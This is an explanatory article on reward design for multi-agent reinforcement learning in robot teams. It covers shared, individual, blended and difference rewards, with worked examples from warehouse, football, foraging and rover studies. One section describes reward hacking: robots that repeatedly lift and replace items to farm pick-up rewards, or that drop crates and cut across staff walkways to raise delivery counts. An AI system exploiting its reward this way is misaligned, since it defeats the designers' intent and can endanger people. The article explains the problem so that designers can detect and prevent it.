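# Reward design for teams of learning robots: how the reward changes the behaviour that emerges

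## What a robot team learns from its reward

Reward design for robot teams is the part of multi-agent reinforcement learning in which engineers write the rule for rewarding robots as they learn by trial and error. The robots share a workspace, such as a warehouse floor or a football pitch. After every step, each robot receives a number, its reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. The engineers don't write the team's strategy, which emerges from this learning.

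The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes a warehouse in which a hundred mobile robots fetch items from racks and bring them to a work station. The designer could reward a robot each time it completes an order, or reward all hundred whenever any one of them does. The robots may learn to behave quite differently under these two rewards, even though the building and the orders are the same.

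### One robot

The standard model for a single learning robot is the Markov decision process. At each time step the robot is in a state s (its position, its load, the obstacles around it) and chooses an action a, such as turning or grasping. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the robot receives a reward r = R(s, a, s′), a single number determined by the reward function R. The robot's policy π gives the probability π(a | s) that it takes action a in state s. Usually the robot doesn't know T or R at the start and discovers them only by acting.

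What the robot learns to maximise is the return, the discounted sum of all its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. Faster deliveries therefore add more to the return. With γ = 0.95, a delivery worth 1 adds 0.60 if it takes ten steps and only 0.08 if it takes fifty. When γ is below 1, discounting also keeps the return finite even if the work never ends, because rewards of at most r_max add up to no more than r_max / (1 − γ). Albrecht and colleagues stress that γ is part of the problem, not a setting of the algorithm. One can read 1 − γ as the chance at each step that the work stops for good, for instance because a battery fails.

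An example from their book shows how changing one reward can change the best policy. A rover has to return to its base. It can drive straight down a steep slope, with an even chance of arriving (+10) or being destroyed (−10). It can also take a longer route, which gives a reward of −1 for each day before the last and carries some risk of getting stuck (−3). With γ = 0.95, the slope is worth 0 on average and the longer route about 4.1, so the best policy is to take the longer route. If the designer had set the reward for being destroyed to −1 instead, the slope would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. A rover that learned perfectly would then take the slope and be destroyed half the time.

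### Several robots

For a team, the usual model is the stochastic game, also called a Markov game. It is a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Rᵢ}, μ⟩, where

- I = {1, …, n} is the set of robots;
- S is the set of states of the world they share;
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to robot i, and one action from each robot makes up the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of the next state, given the joint action;
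- Rᵢ(s, a, s′) is the reward function of robot i;
- μ gives the probabilities of the starting states.

Each robot has its own reward function, which takes the whole team's actions as input, so a robot's reward can depend on what its teammates did. The robots' policies together form the joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ). Robot i's expected return is Uᵢ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)], which depends on every robot's policy.

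Albrecht and colleagues ran a small experiment in which such a game produced a division of labour. Two simulated robots started in the top corners of an 11-by-11 grid. Near the middle were a light item, which either robot could collect alone, and a heavy item, which required both. A robot received a reward of ⅓ for collecting the light item, and each received ⅓ when they collected the heavy one together. The discount factor γ was 0.99. After training, one robot went straight to the heavy item and waited there, while the other picked up the light item on its way to join. They collected both items in 13 steps. The reward function did not reward waiting or splitting up, but the robots learned to do both because discounting reduced the value of later rewards and a robot received nothing for the heavy item on its own.

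### Why a team is harder to steer

Two robots meet at opposite ends of a doorway wide enough for only one. Each can go or wait. If one goes and the other waits, the reward function gives 2 to the robot that goes first and 1 to the robot that waits and then follows. Each robot gets 0 if both wait and loses 4 if both go and collide. In the table, robot 1's reward is listed first.

| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 waits |
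|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 goes** | −4, −4 | 2, 1 |
| **Robot 1 waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

This is a relative of the game of Chicken, which the textbook illustrates with two vehicles on a collision course.

To robot 1, robot 2 is part of the world. The transition probabilities that robot 1 experiences are T₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) π₂(a₂ | s), summed over robot 2's actions, and they change whenever robot 2's policy π₂ does. Early in training, when robot 2 goes half the time, robot 1 gets an average reward of −1 for going and 0.5 for waiting, so it learns to wait. Robot 2 learns the same thing for the same reason. Once both nearly always wait, the average reward for going rises to almost 2, and what each robot learned earlier is out of date. Researchers call this non-stationarity. It removes most of the guarantees that hold for single-robot learning. As of 2024, according to Albrecht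 and colleagues, every known proof that team learning converges applied only to restricted kinds of game, some with only two agents and two actions each.

Robots also see only part of their world: a camera cannot see round a corner, and a robot may not know what a teammate has just done. The partially observable version of the game therefore gives each robot i a set of observations Oᵢ and a probability for each observation, and the robot's policy chooses actions based on the history of its observations. The reward still depends on the true state, so a robot at the doorway that cannot see its partner will sometimes earn 2 and sometimes lose 4 for the same action in what looks like the same situation. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes the case where such a team shares one reward. In the worst case, the effort needed to find the best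 joint policy is essentially doubly exponential, whereas for a single decision-maker in a fully observed problem it grows only polynomially.

The doorway also raises the problem of where learning can settle. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which no robot can raise its own return by changing its policy alone. In symbols, Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(π) for every robot i and every alternative policy πᵢ′, where π₋ᵢ denotes the other robots' policies. The doorway has three equilibria. In the first, robot 1 goes and robot 2 waits. Robot 1 would drop from 2 to 0 by waiting, and robot 2 would drop from 1 to −4 by going. In the second, the roles are reversed. In the third, each robot goes with probability 2/7. Each then earns only about 0.29 on average, and they collide about one time in twelve.

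So the reward function, although complete and precise, does not determine which robot gives way. Giving both robots the sum of their rewards would not settle it either, because each would then receive 3 whichever went first. A penalty of 3 on robot 2 whenever it goes would settle it, because robot 2 would then do better by waiting whatever robot 1 does, and robot 1's best reply is to go. But the same penalty would make robot 2 wait even when the doorway is empty, since its reward for passing through would be 2 − 3 = −1.

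Some equilibria are also worse than others for everyone, and learning can drift towards the worse one. Suppose two robots can either fetch small boxes separately or lift a large crate together, with rewards taken from a game known as Stag Hunt. If they lift the crate together, they get 4 each. If both fetch boxes, they get 2 each. A robot that tries the crate alone gets 0, while its partner gets 3 for a box. Lifting together and fetching boxes separately are both Nash equilibria. Against a partner that still acts at random, though, the crate averages 2 and the box 2.5, so early experience favours boxes, and each robot that switches to boxes makes the crate less attractive to the other. Albrecht and colleagues warn that robots learning separately are prone to settling on the worse equilibrium in this way. Raising the reward for lifting together from 4 to 6 would raise the crate's early average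 to 3 and make early experience favour the crate, even though lifting together was already the better joint choice.

### Intention, team metric and reward

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) distinguishes world utility, the number that rates a whole system, from the private reward that each learner pursues. In one of its examples, a group of planetary exploration vehicles is rated by the quality of the scientific data they collect. The paper describes the designer's task as an inverse problem: given the world utility, find private rewards that will make it high when the learners pursue them. A plainer name for world utility is the team metric, the number by which people judge the team's work, such as items delivered or goal difference.

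Wolpert and Tumer took that number as given. In practice somebody has to choose it, and it may capture only part of what people want. A warehouse manager's intention is for complete orders to go out on time, with the goods undamaged and the staff safe. The team metric might be items delivered per hour, and the reward function might give a robot 0.1 for picking up an item and 1 for setting it down at the station. A team can do well by one of these three and badly by another.

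Reward hacking means scoring high on the reward as written while failing to do what the designer wanted. It can happen when the reward differs from the team metric. Suppose the station is 20 steps from the rack and γ is 0.99. A robot that carries items back and forth forever has a return of about 2.8, counted from its first pick-up. A robot that stays at the rack, lifting an item and putting it back on alternate steps, has a return of 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 5.0. It delivers nothing, but at this distance any pick-up payment above roughly 0.05 gives it the higher return. The manager would notice, because deliveries would stop.

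The gap between the team metric and the intention is more dangerous because people can't detect it from the metric they watch. When robots save time by dropping crates from a height or cutting across the staff walkway, their reward and the deliveries per hour both go up. Somebody has to open the crates or watch the floor to discover the problem.

Poor teamwork can come from a fault in learning or coordination rather than from reward hacking. If the doorway robots both wait for ever, for example, they fail at their job but also receive no reward. A high return alongside poor work suggests a fault in the reward function. Engineers have to make this check for each robot, because a robot rewarded for its own deliveries can raise its return by taking the nearest items from its teammates, while the team delivers less. Wolpert and Tumer warned of this kind of problem, in which agents work at cross-purposes,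 and compared it to the tragedy of the commons.

### Learning separately or together

The robots need their reward only during training, after which their policies are fixed. Designers organise training in two main ways. Independent learners each run a single-robot algorithm on their own observations, actions and rewards, and treat their teammates as part of the environment. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the training program may use information from the whole team, often in a simulator, but each finished policy uses only its own robot's observations. A common form trains a critic, a network that estimates returns from the full state and the joint action, and discards it afterwards. Amato notes that nobody has formally defined the approach, and he includes in it the use of any information that is available during training but not afterwards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*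 (2026) calls the approach the dominant paradigm for cooperative teams. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends it for robot swarms and groups of drones, but cautions that training needs central infrastructure, which is unavailable in some settings.

When robots learn in a simulator, the reward can depend on facts that no robot senses, such as a blockage two aisles away. The reward for robots that learn on a real floor can depend only on what sensors or people there can measure.

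### The designer's decisions

The decisions come in a rough order. The designer first chooses whom to reward: each robot for what it did itself (an individual reward) or every robot for what the team achieved (a shared reward). The designer then decides what contribution to reward, because a robot that drove to the wrong rack did nothing towards the delivery that earned its team a point. Rewards can be sparse, given only for rare events such as a delivery, or dense, given at most steps for apparent progress. If robots make deliveries too seldom to learn from them, the designer may add shaping terms, which are extra rewards meant only to guide learning. One kind, potential-based shaping, aims to do this without changing the goal. Collisions and wasted energy call for penalties, and each penalty needs a weight, as the penalty for losing the rover did. An engineer has to write the reward function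 by hand, or a program has to propose and tune it. Finally, people have to test whether the trained team does what they wanted, using more than the reward that trained it.

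## Choosing whether to pay each robot or the whole team

When a warehouse robot sets an item down at the station, the designer can reward only that robot (an individual reward) or every robot on the floor (a shared reward). Older papers call these local and global reinforcement. With an individual reward, a robot can easily learn which of its actions were worthwhile, but it gains nothing from work that only helps its teammates. A shared reward gives it credit for that work, but most of the rewards it receives have little to do with its own actions. The better choice depends on the task. In two studies of learning robots from the late 1990s, shared reward performed clearly best on one task and worst on the other.

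### Robots that learned football

Balch, in *Learning Roles* (1997), trained teams of four simulated robots to play football against a fixed opponent. The pitch had walls instead of touchlines, each goal spanned the full width of its end, and play went on without a break after every goal. A robot could use three ready-made skills:

- move to the ball, which knocks the ball away from the robot on contact;
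- get behind the ball, meaning between the ball and its own goal;
- move to the back third of the pitch while staying drawn towards the ball.

Each robot chose among three skills based only on whether it was behind the ball. Three skills in each of two situations make nine possible policies per robot, and so 9⁴ = 6,561 possible teams of four. Balch wrote the opposing team by hand. All four of its robots got behind the ball when they were in front of it. Once behind it, three forwards moved to the ball and a goalie stayed back. Both teams had the same skills and sensors, so any difference in results came from learning.

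The robots learned by Q-learning, in which each robot keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from using skill a in situation s. After every step, the robot moves this estimate a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best skill in the new situation.

Balch compared two reward rules. Under the shared rule, all four robots received +1 when their team scored and −1 when the opponents scored. Under the individual rule, only the robot closest to the ball received the +1 or −1. He ran ten trials with each rule, and each trial consisted of 100 games of ten goals.

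| | Shared reward | Individual reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Average score** | 6–4 win | 4–6 loss |
| **Learned policies** | one forward, one or two mid-backs, one or two goalies | four forwards |
| **Social entropy** | 1.5 | 0 |
| **Policy changes per game, after 100 games** | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The forwards and goalies learned policies identical to the hand-written ones. The mid-back learned a new policy, in which it always tried to get behind the ball, even when it was already there.

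Social entropy, Balch's measure of diversity, describes how far a team has split into groups that behave differently. If a share pₖ of the robots belongs to group k, then

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

One shared-reward team had two single robots and a pair, so its shares were ¼, ¼ and ½. Each single robot contributes ¼ × 2 = 0.5 and the pair contributes ½ × 1 = 0.5, for a total score of 1.5. Four identical robots score 0, and four with different policies would score 2. The hand-written team of three forwards and a goalie scores 0.81. Researchers have since devised finer measures, but this one is enough to distinguish the two kinds of team here.

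If "closest" means closest among the four teammates, exactly one robot receives the reward for each goal, so the four individual rewards add up to the shared one. Over a whole game, they add up to the goal difference, which was Balch's team metric. The two rules then differ only in how they divide that total among the robots.

The average score of 4–6 in a ten-goal game can be used to show why no robot learned to defend. If all four robots play as forwards, each is closest to the ball for about one goal scored and 1.5 conceded, so its individual rewards add up to −0.5. If one of them stays back as a goalie instead, the team has the same four policies as its opponents, so the average score becomes 5–5. Suppose the goalie is closest to the ball for four of the five goals conceded and none of those scored. The change helps the team and raises the shared reward from −2 to 0, but it lowers the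 goalie's individual total from −0.5 to −4. The "four of five" is a guess, but the goalie's individual total falls as long as it is closest for more than 0.5 conceded goals per game on average. Balch likewise explains that a defender would receive frequent penalties and no positive rewards.

The experiment was limited in that the simulated sensors were perfect, there was only one opponent, and the shared-reward average includes games from the start of training. The shared-reward teams took longer to settle, and some had not settled after 100 games. In the unsettled teams, one robot kept switching between goalie and mid-back. The entropy stayed at 1.5 because the groups still had one, one and two members.

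### The opposite result in foraging

Two years later, Balch applied the same approach to a collecting task in *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging* (1999). The robots had to collect red and blue objects scattered among obstacles and bring each one to the bin of the matching colour. Each robot chose among six skills, such as wandering, approaching the nearest visible red object or heading for the blue bin. Its choice depended on nine yes-or-no facts, including whether it could see a red object and whether it was holding one.

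Balch tested teams of one to eight simulated robots in five randomly generated arenas. The individual rule rewarded the robot that made a delivery, and the shared rule rewarded all the robots whenever any of them made one. He also tried the roboticist Maja Matarić's rule, which gave each robot extra rewards for intermediate steps such as picking up an object.

This time the shared reward produced the worst teams. The two rules that rewarded robots separately did best, and Balch found no statistically significant difference between the teams they produced, or between those teams and the best one he had written by hand. The shared-reward teams were again the most diverse, at every team size from two robots up. Across the learned teams, greater diversity was associated with fewer deliveries, whereas in football it had been associated with better results. Balch also ran policies learned under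 the individual reward on real Nomad robots, singly and in pairs. The robots collected more after training than before, but he did not test the shared reward on hardware.

Some of the diversity in the foraging teams may have come from the robots' random initial Q-tables rather than from specialisation. The random tables made the teams most diverse before they had learned anything, and a reward that trained them poorly could have left some of those initial differences in place. Social entropy cannot distinguish such differences from a useful division of labour. In the football study, every Q-table started at zero, so the roles must have developed during training.

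In both tasks, individual rewards made the robots more alike. Balch attributed this to the direct link between a robot's action and its reward. If approaching a visible object leads to a delivery for one robot, it does so for the others too, and they all learn to do it. He was less sure why diversity helped in football and not in foraging, but suggested that football is unavoidably a team activity, while a robot can forage alone.

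### When a team needs specialists

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, turn that suggestion into something a designer can calculate. Each robot i has one unit of effort and puts an amount rᵢⱼ of it into task j. An inner rule T turns the robots' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and an outer rule U combines the task scores into the team's reward:

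R = U(T(efforts on task 1), …, T(efforts on task M))

R_hom is the highest reward the team can earn if all the robots divide their effort in the same way, and R_het is the highest it can earn if each may choose its own division. The heterogeneity gain, ΔR = R_het − R_hom, is positive when a team of specialists can earn more than any team of identical generalists.

In one example, two robots have two tasks, and the team's reward is the lower of the two task scores. Specialists each put all their effort into a different task, while generalists each split their effort equally between the two.

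| How a task is scored | Specialists earn | Generalists earn | ΔR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single effort | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the efforts | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of the squared efforts | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the square roots of the efforts | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Holding a door open is a task of the first kind, because two robots that each push half as hard as necessary leave it shut. Sweeping a floor is closer to the second, because two half-shifts clean as much as one full shift. Squared efforts describe work in which a robot loses time whenever it changes jobs, and square roots describe work in which the first hour achieves the most. In the last row, ΔR is 0 rather than negative because a team that is allowed to specialise can choose not to.

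The general condition concerns how a task's score changes when the robots divide a fixed total of effort less evenly. The inner rule is Schur-convex if the score never falls and Schur-concave if it never rises. One division is at least as uneven as another with the same total if, for every k, its k largest efforts add up to at least as much as the other's k largest. For example, (1, 0) is more uneven than (0.5, 0.5).

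Amir and colleagues prove that ΔR is zero when every task score is Schur-concave. In any team, replacing each robot's effort on a task with the team's average effort on that task keeps the total the same but divides it evenly, so the score doesn't fall. Doing this for every task produces a team of identical robots that earns at least as much as the original.

The proof for the opposite case concentrates the same total effort in fewer robots. If every task score is strictly Schur-convex and the team's reward rises with each score, this raises the scores, so ΔR is positive. The exception is a job where identical robots do best by all working on a single task, because their effort is already as concentrated as it can be. The outer rule also matters, because a team that earns only its highest task score gains nothing from spreading out across tasks, since all the robots can do the same one.

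Amir and colleagues then tested whether robots would learn what the theory predicts. They compared teams whose robots each had their own neural network with teams whose robots shared one, giving both the same shared reward. The first test was an abstract game in which each of four robots chose one of four tasks. When a task's score was the best effort by any single robot, separate networks gained 1.0 if the team's reward was the lowest task score and 0.75 if it was the average. Both figures match the theory exactly.

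In a simulator where two robots had to steer towards two goals, the corresponding gains were 0.21 and 0.12. Under the lowest-score rule, the robots with a shared network both drove to the midpoint between the goals and covered neither. In a football drill, two robots had to deal with the ball and an opponent, and part of their reward followed the same pattern. The gains were 1.76 and 1.18, compared with 0.01 and −0.08 under two control rewards where the theory predicted no gain. This result is encouraging but doesn't test the theorems, because the drill also rewarded the robots for moving the ball towards the goal, which the theory doesn't cover.

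Both of Balch's results fit this account. A football robot that defends half the time leaves its goal open for the other half, and a second robot with the same policy tends to leave it open at the same moments. One robot defending full time is therefore worth more than two defending half the time, so the team needs a goalie. In foraging, the team's total is the sum of the deliveries. Two robots that each divide their time between red and blue objects bring in as much as a red specialist and a blue one, provided switching doesn't slow them down.

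Foraging robots should also spread out, because two robots that go for the same object bring home only one. Amir and colleagues analyse a collecting game in which any robot can pick up any item. With four robots and four items, the team collects four items per step if it spreads out, but only one if it crowds onto one square. Robots with identical policies can still spread out if they see different things. Balch's foragers stood in different places, and each approached the object nearest to it. When Amir and colleagues gave the goal-seeking robots a sensor that detected their teammates, the advantage of separate networks shrank as the sensor's range grew. In Balch's football game, however, the only input was whether a robot was behind the ball, which did little to distinguish the four robots. A designer whose robots all crowd into the same job may therefore be able to solve the problem with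 a better sensor, without changing the reward.

The designer can use this theory to predict whether specialists would earn the team more, but not whether individual rewards would produce them, because every team in those experiments had a shared reward. That depends on a second condition, which is met when individual rewards add up to the team metric and each robot's actions affect only its own reward. Individual rewards are then safe, because a robot that raises its own reward raises the team's total by the same amount. Balch's foragers came close to meeting this condition as long as they stayed out of one another's way. His footballers met only the first part, because a goalie's saves spared its teammates penalties without increasing its own total.

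### The costs of a shared reward

A shared reward seems like the safe default because it can equal the team metric. Its main drawback is that each robot has to detect its own effect on a reward that all the robots influence.

Suppose a warehouse robot tries a new route that adds one delivery an hour, and every robot's hourly count varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The improvement is as large as the standard deviation of the robot's own count. The total for 100 robots has a standard deviation of √100 = 10, so the improvement is only a tenth of that. Estimating the improvement equally precisely from the team total therefore takes 100 times as many hours. In general, with n robots, using the team total instead of individual counts requires about n times as much experience.

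Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2005), prove that no learning algorithm can avoid growth of roughly this kind in the worst case. They construct a very simple problem in which each of n robots chooses once between two actions. One action earns it 1 and the other earns it 0, and the learner sees only the average over the team. To come within 0.05 of the best possible average, the learner needs at least

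m ≥ (0.32n − 1.39) / ln(n + 1)

trials on some problem of this kind. The proof counts possible outcomes. The average can take only n + 1 values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)ᵐ different records, and a learner can arrive at no more policies than there are records. If the right actions are set at random, any one policy has an exponentially small chance, at most e^(−0.32n), of being nearly right. The learner therefore needs enough records to make up for those odds, which means that m has to grow almost in proportion to n.

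The formula gives a minimum of 7 trials for 100 robots, 47 for 1,000 and 348 for 10,000. If each robot saw its own reward, one trial would be enough for a team of any size, because a reward of 0 would show that the other action was right. Bagnell and Ng estimate that 100,000 traffic lights, with one trial a day, might take on the order of 100,000 days to learn from the overall traffic flow. The minimum guaranteed by their formula is about 2,800 days, or more than seven years.

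For ten robots the formula gives a bound of less than one trial, so it places no limit on a team as small as Balch's. His football robots did settle more slowly when they shared a reward, but the bound doesn't explain why.

Bagnell and Ng also show that with individual rewards the number of trials needed can grow as slowly as the logarithm of n. They assume that each robot directly influences only a few known neighbours and that the robots explore every local situation often enough. The learner estimates how each neighbourhood works and then computes a policy offline, which can take a lot of computation. In a simulated network of computers that kept failing and needed restarting, a learner using only neighbourhood rewards needed about the same number of examples at every size tested, up to more than 100 machines. With the team reward, the number grew roughly in proportion to the size of the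 network. But they warn that the learner using neighbourhood rewards is not guaranteed to find the best joint policy. Their theory also assumes that the team reward is the average of the individual ones, as in foraging, so the result doesn't help a designer who has no individual reward that would make a robot defend.

A second problem with a shared reward appears when one robot learns faster than another. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call it the lazy agent problem. For example, suppose robot A has learned to carry ten items an hour through a narrow corridor while robot B still moves almost at random. When B enters the corridor, it delivers one item but gets in A's way, so A delivers only seven. The total falls from ten to eight, so B learns from the shared reward to stay out. The two might deliver sixteen an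 hour with practice, but B never gets it. An individual reward would have given B one point for entering and none for staying away.

Sunehag and colleagues observed this in two-player grid worlds, not with robots. It happened when a single learner controlled both players, which shows that centralised training does not prevent it. Their remedy leaves the shared reward as it is and changes how the players learn from it. The training program estimates the team's return as a sum of separate estimates, one for each player:

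Q(h₁, h₂, a₁, a₂) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂)

Here hᵢ is what player i has observed so far and aᵢ is its action. The program adjusts the sum to fit the team's rewards, and each player then uses its own part of the sum to choose its actions. In a task where two players fetched items and brought them back, each part came to predict its own player's pick-ups and drop-offs, although the program had never received separate rewards for each player. Over seven tasks with ten runs each, these learners did much better than independent learners or a single central one.

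When the players had separate networks, splitting the estimate did not stop one of them from becoming lazy on the hardest map, where both had to fetch items through one corridor. Sharing a network prevented this, because whatever one player learned the other learned too, and the players mastered the task when each also received a label with its role. Sharing worked less well in a game where one player's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

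### Mixing own and team reward

The designer can also give each robot its own reward plus part of what its teammates earn:

Rᵢ = rᵢ + w Σ rⱼ, summed over the teammates j ≠ i

The weight w sets how much teammates' rewards count toward each robot's reward. At w = 0 each robot receives only its own reward, and at w = 1 every robot receives the team's total. Negative weights make robots compete; with two robots and w = −1, whatever one gains the other loses.

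The table gives three things that robot 1 might do in a warehouse, with invented effects on the rewards of both robots.

| Robot 1's action | Own reward | Robot 2's reward | Team total | Worthwhile for robot 1 if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks robot 2's aisle | −0.1 | −1 | −1.1 | w < −0.1 |
| Takes an item robot 2 has come for | +1 | −1.2 | −0.2 | w < 0.83 |
| Moves a fallen box out of robot 2's path | −0.2 | +1 | +0.8 | w > 0.2 |

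As w rises, the robot first stops sabotaging its teammate, then starts to help, and stops taking the teammate's items only when w is near the top of its range. At w = 0.5, it clears the path but still steals the item. An equal blend of the two rewards may therefore remove only some of the bad behaviour.

An action that lowers a robot's own reward by c and raises its teammates' total reward by b is worthwhile when wb > c. Biologists know this inequality as Hamilton's rule, with genetic relatedness in place of w. The goalie in the football example loses 3.5 by defending, but the team's total rises by 2, so its three teammates gain 5.5 between them. Defending is therefore worthwhile only when w exceeds 3.5 / 5.5, or about 0.64. A much smaller w is enough in one of Sunehag and colleagues' games, where a player loses 1 point for eating a lemon but can clear the way for a teammate to eat an apple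 worth 10. If one lemon opens the way to one apple, w only has to exceed 0.1.

These thresholds matter because a larger w also makes each robot's reward noisier. If the rewards of n robots vary independently and equally, the variance of the blended reward is 1 + w²(n − 1) times that of a robot's own. For 100 robots, this is 100 at w = 1, about 41 at w = 0.64 and 2 at w = 0.1. A sensible choice is the smallest weight that makes the necessary sacrifices worthwhile, but the designer will rarely know c and b in advance, so will usually have to try several weights.

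Weights from different blends are not comparable. Another natural formula is (1 − λ) times the robot's own reward plus λ times the team's average reward. With this formula, the same goalie starts to defend only when λ exceeds 0.875, because averaging divides the goalie's benefit to the team by four.

Few experiments have tested blended rewards on robot teams. Balch describes one from 1994, in which Matarić trained three foraging robots. Each received a reward for progress towards its own goal, another that depended on whether it was repeating a teammate's behaviour, and a "vicarious" one that followed the rewards its teammates received. The robots did best with all three, and without them their behaviour never settled. This supports a blend, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the vicarious reward.

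A more recent comparison suggests that changing who receives the reward is sometimes not enough. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Aina and Ha (2025) trained simulated robots to fetch pellets through a narrow tunnel. After weighting, a robot received 0.5 for each step towards its goal, 10 for picking up a pellet and 20 for bringing it home, and lost 0.4 if it ran into another robot while not carrying a pellet. The "global" version mixed team and individual rewards, because the team shared the pellet rewards equally but each robot kept its own progress rewards and collision penalties.

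Both versions worked with one or two robots but broke down with three or four. Four robots trained with the global version still jammed the tunnel. This was probably because a robot at the entrance could not tell what the robots inside were doing, and no reward can teach a robot to give way to something it cannot detect. Aina and Ha added a map of virtual scent marks that showed each robot the recent activity in nearby cells. They also trained new robots one at a time while keeping the policies of the earlier ones fixed. With these changes, teams of eight delivered 110 pellets per episode, compared with 35 for independent learners without the changes.

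In a team of five trained this way, two robots stopped fetching pellets and waited while the others worked. Their waiting may have helped the team. Aina and Ha found that teams of four or more delivered most when the work was unevenly divided, because fewer robots in the tunnel meant fewer jams. An engineer can test whether an idle robot is lazy or usefully resting by making it work, training the team further and checking whether deliveries rise. This team shared the reward for pellets, so the resting robots still earned something from every delivery. If each robot had been rewarded only for its own pellets, resting would have earned them nothing, giving them a reason to go back into the tunnel.

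## Paying each robot for its own contribution

An individual reward gives a robot no reason to help its teammates, and a shared reward makes it hard for the robot to detect its own small effect on the team's score. To avoid both problems, Wolpert and Tumer proposed the difference reward, which is the team's score minus what the score would have been without that robot's contribution.

### How the difference reward works

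Let z describe what every robot does, and let G(z) be the resulting team score. Robot i's difference reward is

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

The second term, the counterfactual, is the score in the same situation without robot i. When removing a robot makes no sense, for instance because it is holding up one end of a beam, the designer can instead replace its action with a default one, such as standing still, and subtract the resulting score.

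Suppose robot i changes its action, so that z becomes z′, while its teammates carry on as before. Then

Dᵢ(z′) − Dᵢ(z) = [G(z′) − G(z₋ᵢ)] − [G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)] = G(z′) − G(z)

The counterfactual doesn't depend on robot i's action, so when the robot changes its action, its reward changes by the same amount as the team's. This property is called alignment. A shared reward has it too, but an individual reward often doesn't. The goalie in Balch's football game lost 3.5 points of individual reward by defending, although the team gained 2. With a difference reward, the goalie would have gained 2 as well.

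A good reward also needs learnability: it should depend mainly on the robot's own actions, so that the robot can discover which of them were good. Yliniemi, Agogino and Tumer (2014) call this sensitivity in *Multirobot Coordination for Space Exploration*. If 100 warehouse robots make deliveries without affecting one another, the score without robot i is the total for the other 99. Subtracting that from the team's score leaves robot i's own count, which removes the noise that made the shared reward so slow to learn from. When robots affect one another, some noise remains, but only from the teammates whose work overlaps with robot i's.

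The derivation of alignment lets only one robot change its action at a time, so the difference reward has the same Nash equilibria as the shared reward. If two robots have settled on fetching boxes separately, neither gains by switching alone, even if they would earn more by lifting a crate together.

The other limit arises because designers usually compute the reward one step at a time. The derivation holds for a whole episode if the counterfactual reruns the episode from the start without robot i, but a step-by-step counterfactual starts from the current state, which already reflects what the robot did earlier. If a robot dropped a box in an aisle an hour ago, removing the robot now leaves the box where it is. The box lowers both terms equally, so the delays it causes don't reduce the robot's reward.

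### Three rovers and three sites

Three rovers explore sites A, B and C, which are worth 10, 6 and 4 points. A second rover at the same site adds nothing. Rovers 1 and 2 are at A and rover 3 is at B, so the team scores 16. Without either rover 1 or rover 2, the score would still be 16 because the other covers A, so each has a difference reward of 0. Without rover 3, the score would fall to 10, so its difference reward is 6.

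| Positions of rovers 1, 2 and 3 | Team score | Individual rewards | Difference rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B | 16 | 10, 10, 6 | 0, 0, 6 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 4, 10, 6 | 4, 10, 6 |
| C, C, B | 10 | 4, 4, 6 | 0, 0, 6 |

If rover 1 moves to C, the team score rises to 20 and rover 1's difference reward rises from 0 to 4. Its individual reward would fall from 10 to 4, so a rover trained on individual rewards would stay at A.

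Rover 2's difference reward also rises from 0 to 10, although rover 2 has done nothing new, because it is now the only rover at A. A robot's difference reward can still change because of what a teammate does. The three rewards also need not add up to the team score. In the first row, they total 6 while the team scores 16.

The last row shows what can happen when two robots learn at once. At the start, both rovers at A have the same reason to leave. If both go to C, the team score falls to 10 and each again has a difference reward of 0. Each could now earn 10 by going back to A, but if both do so, they are back where they started. Randomness in when the rovers change their behaviour helps break this cycle, because eventually one will move while the other stays.

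### The rover experiments

Yliniemi and colleagues tested the idea in a simulator where rovers drove freely across a plain, with several low-value sites on the left and one high-value site on the right. The best plan was to send one rover to the high-value site and spread the rest among the low-value sites. Each rover had eight sensor readings, which gave the density of other rovers and of sites in each of the four quarters around it. A small neural network turned these readings into a distance to drive and an angle to turn. The training program adjusted the networks by simulated annealing, which makes random changes and becomes less likely over time to keep those that lower the reward.

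The researchers compared an individual reward for the sites a rover observed, a shared reward for the team's observations, and a difference reward. Under the difference reward, a rover that observed the same site as a teammate was rewarded only for how much better its observation was. The researchers also mapped where each reward was aligned with the team score and where it was sensitive to the rover's own behaviour.

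The individual reward was sensitive everywhere but poorly aligned in the situations rovers met most often. It penalised rovers for being in the empty ground between the two groups of sites, even though one rover had to cross that ground to reach the valuable site. The shared reward was aligned but hardly sensitive. The difference reward was both aligned and sensitive across most of the map, and teams trained with it finished with the highest scores.

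To compute its difference reward, a robot needs to know what its teammates are doing. Two rovers that observe the same site from opposite sides, out of each other's sensor range, will both take full credit for it. When Yliniemi and colleagues limited the rovers' sensors like this, alignment fell slightly but the difference reward still worked well, while teams using the shared reward lost much more performance.

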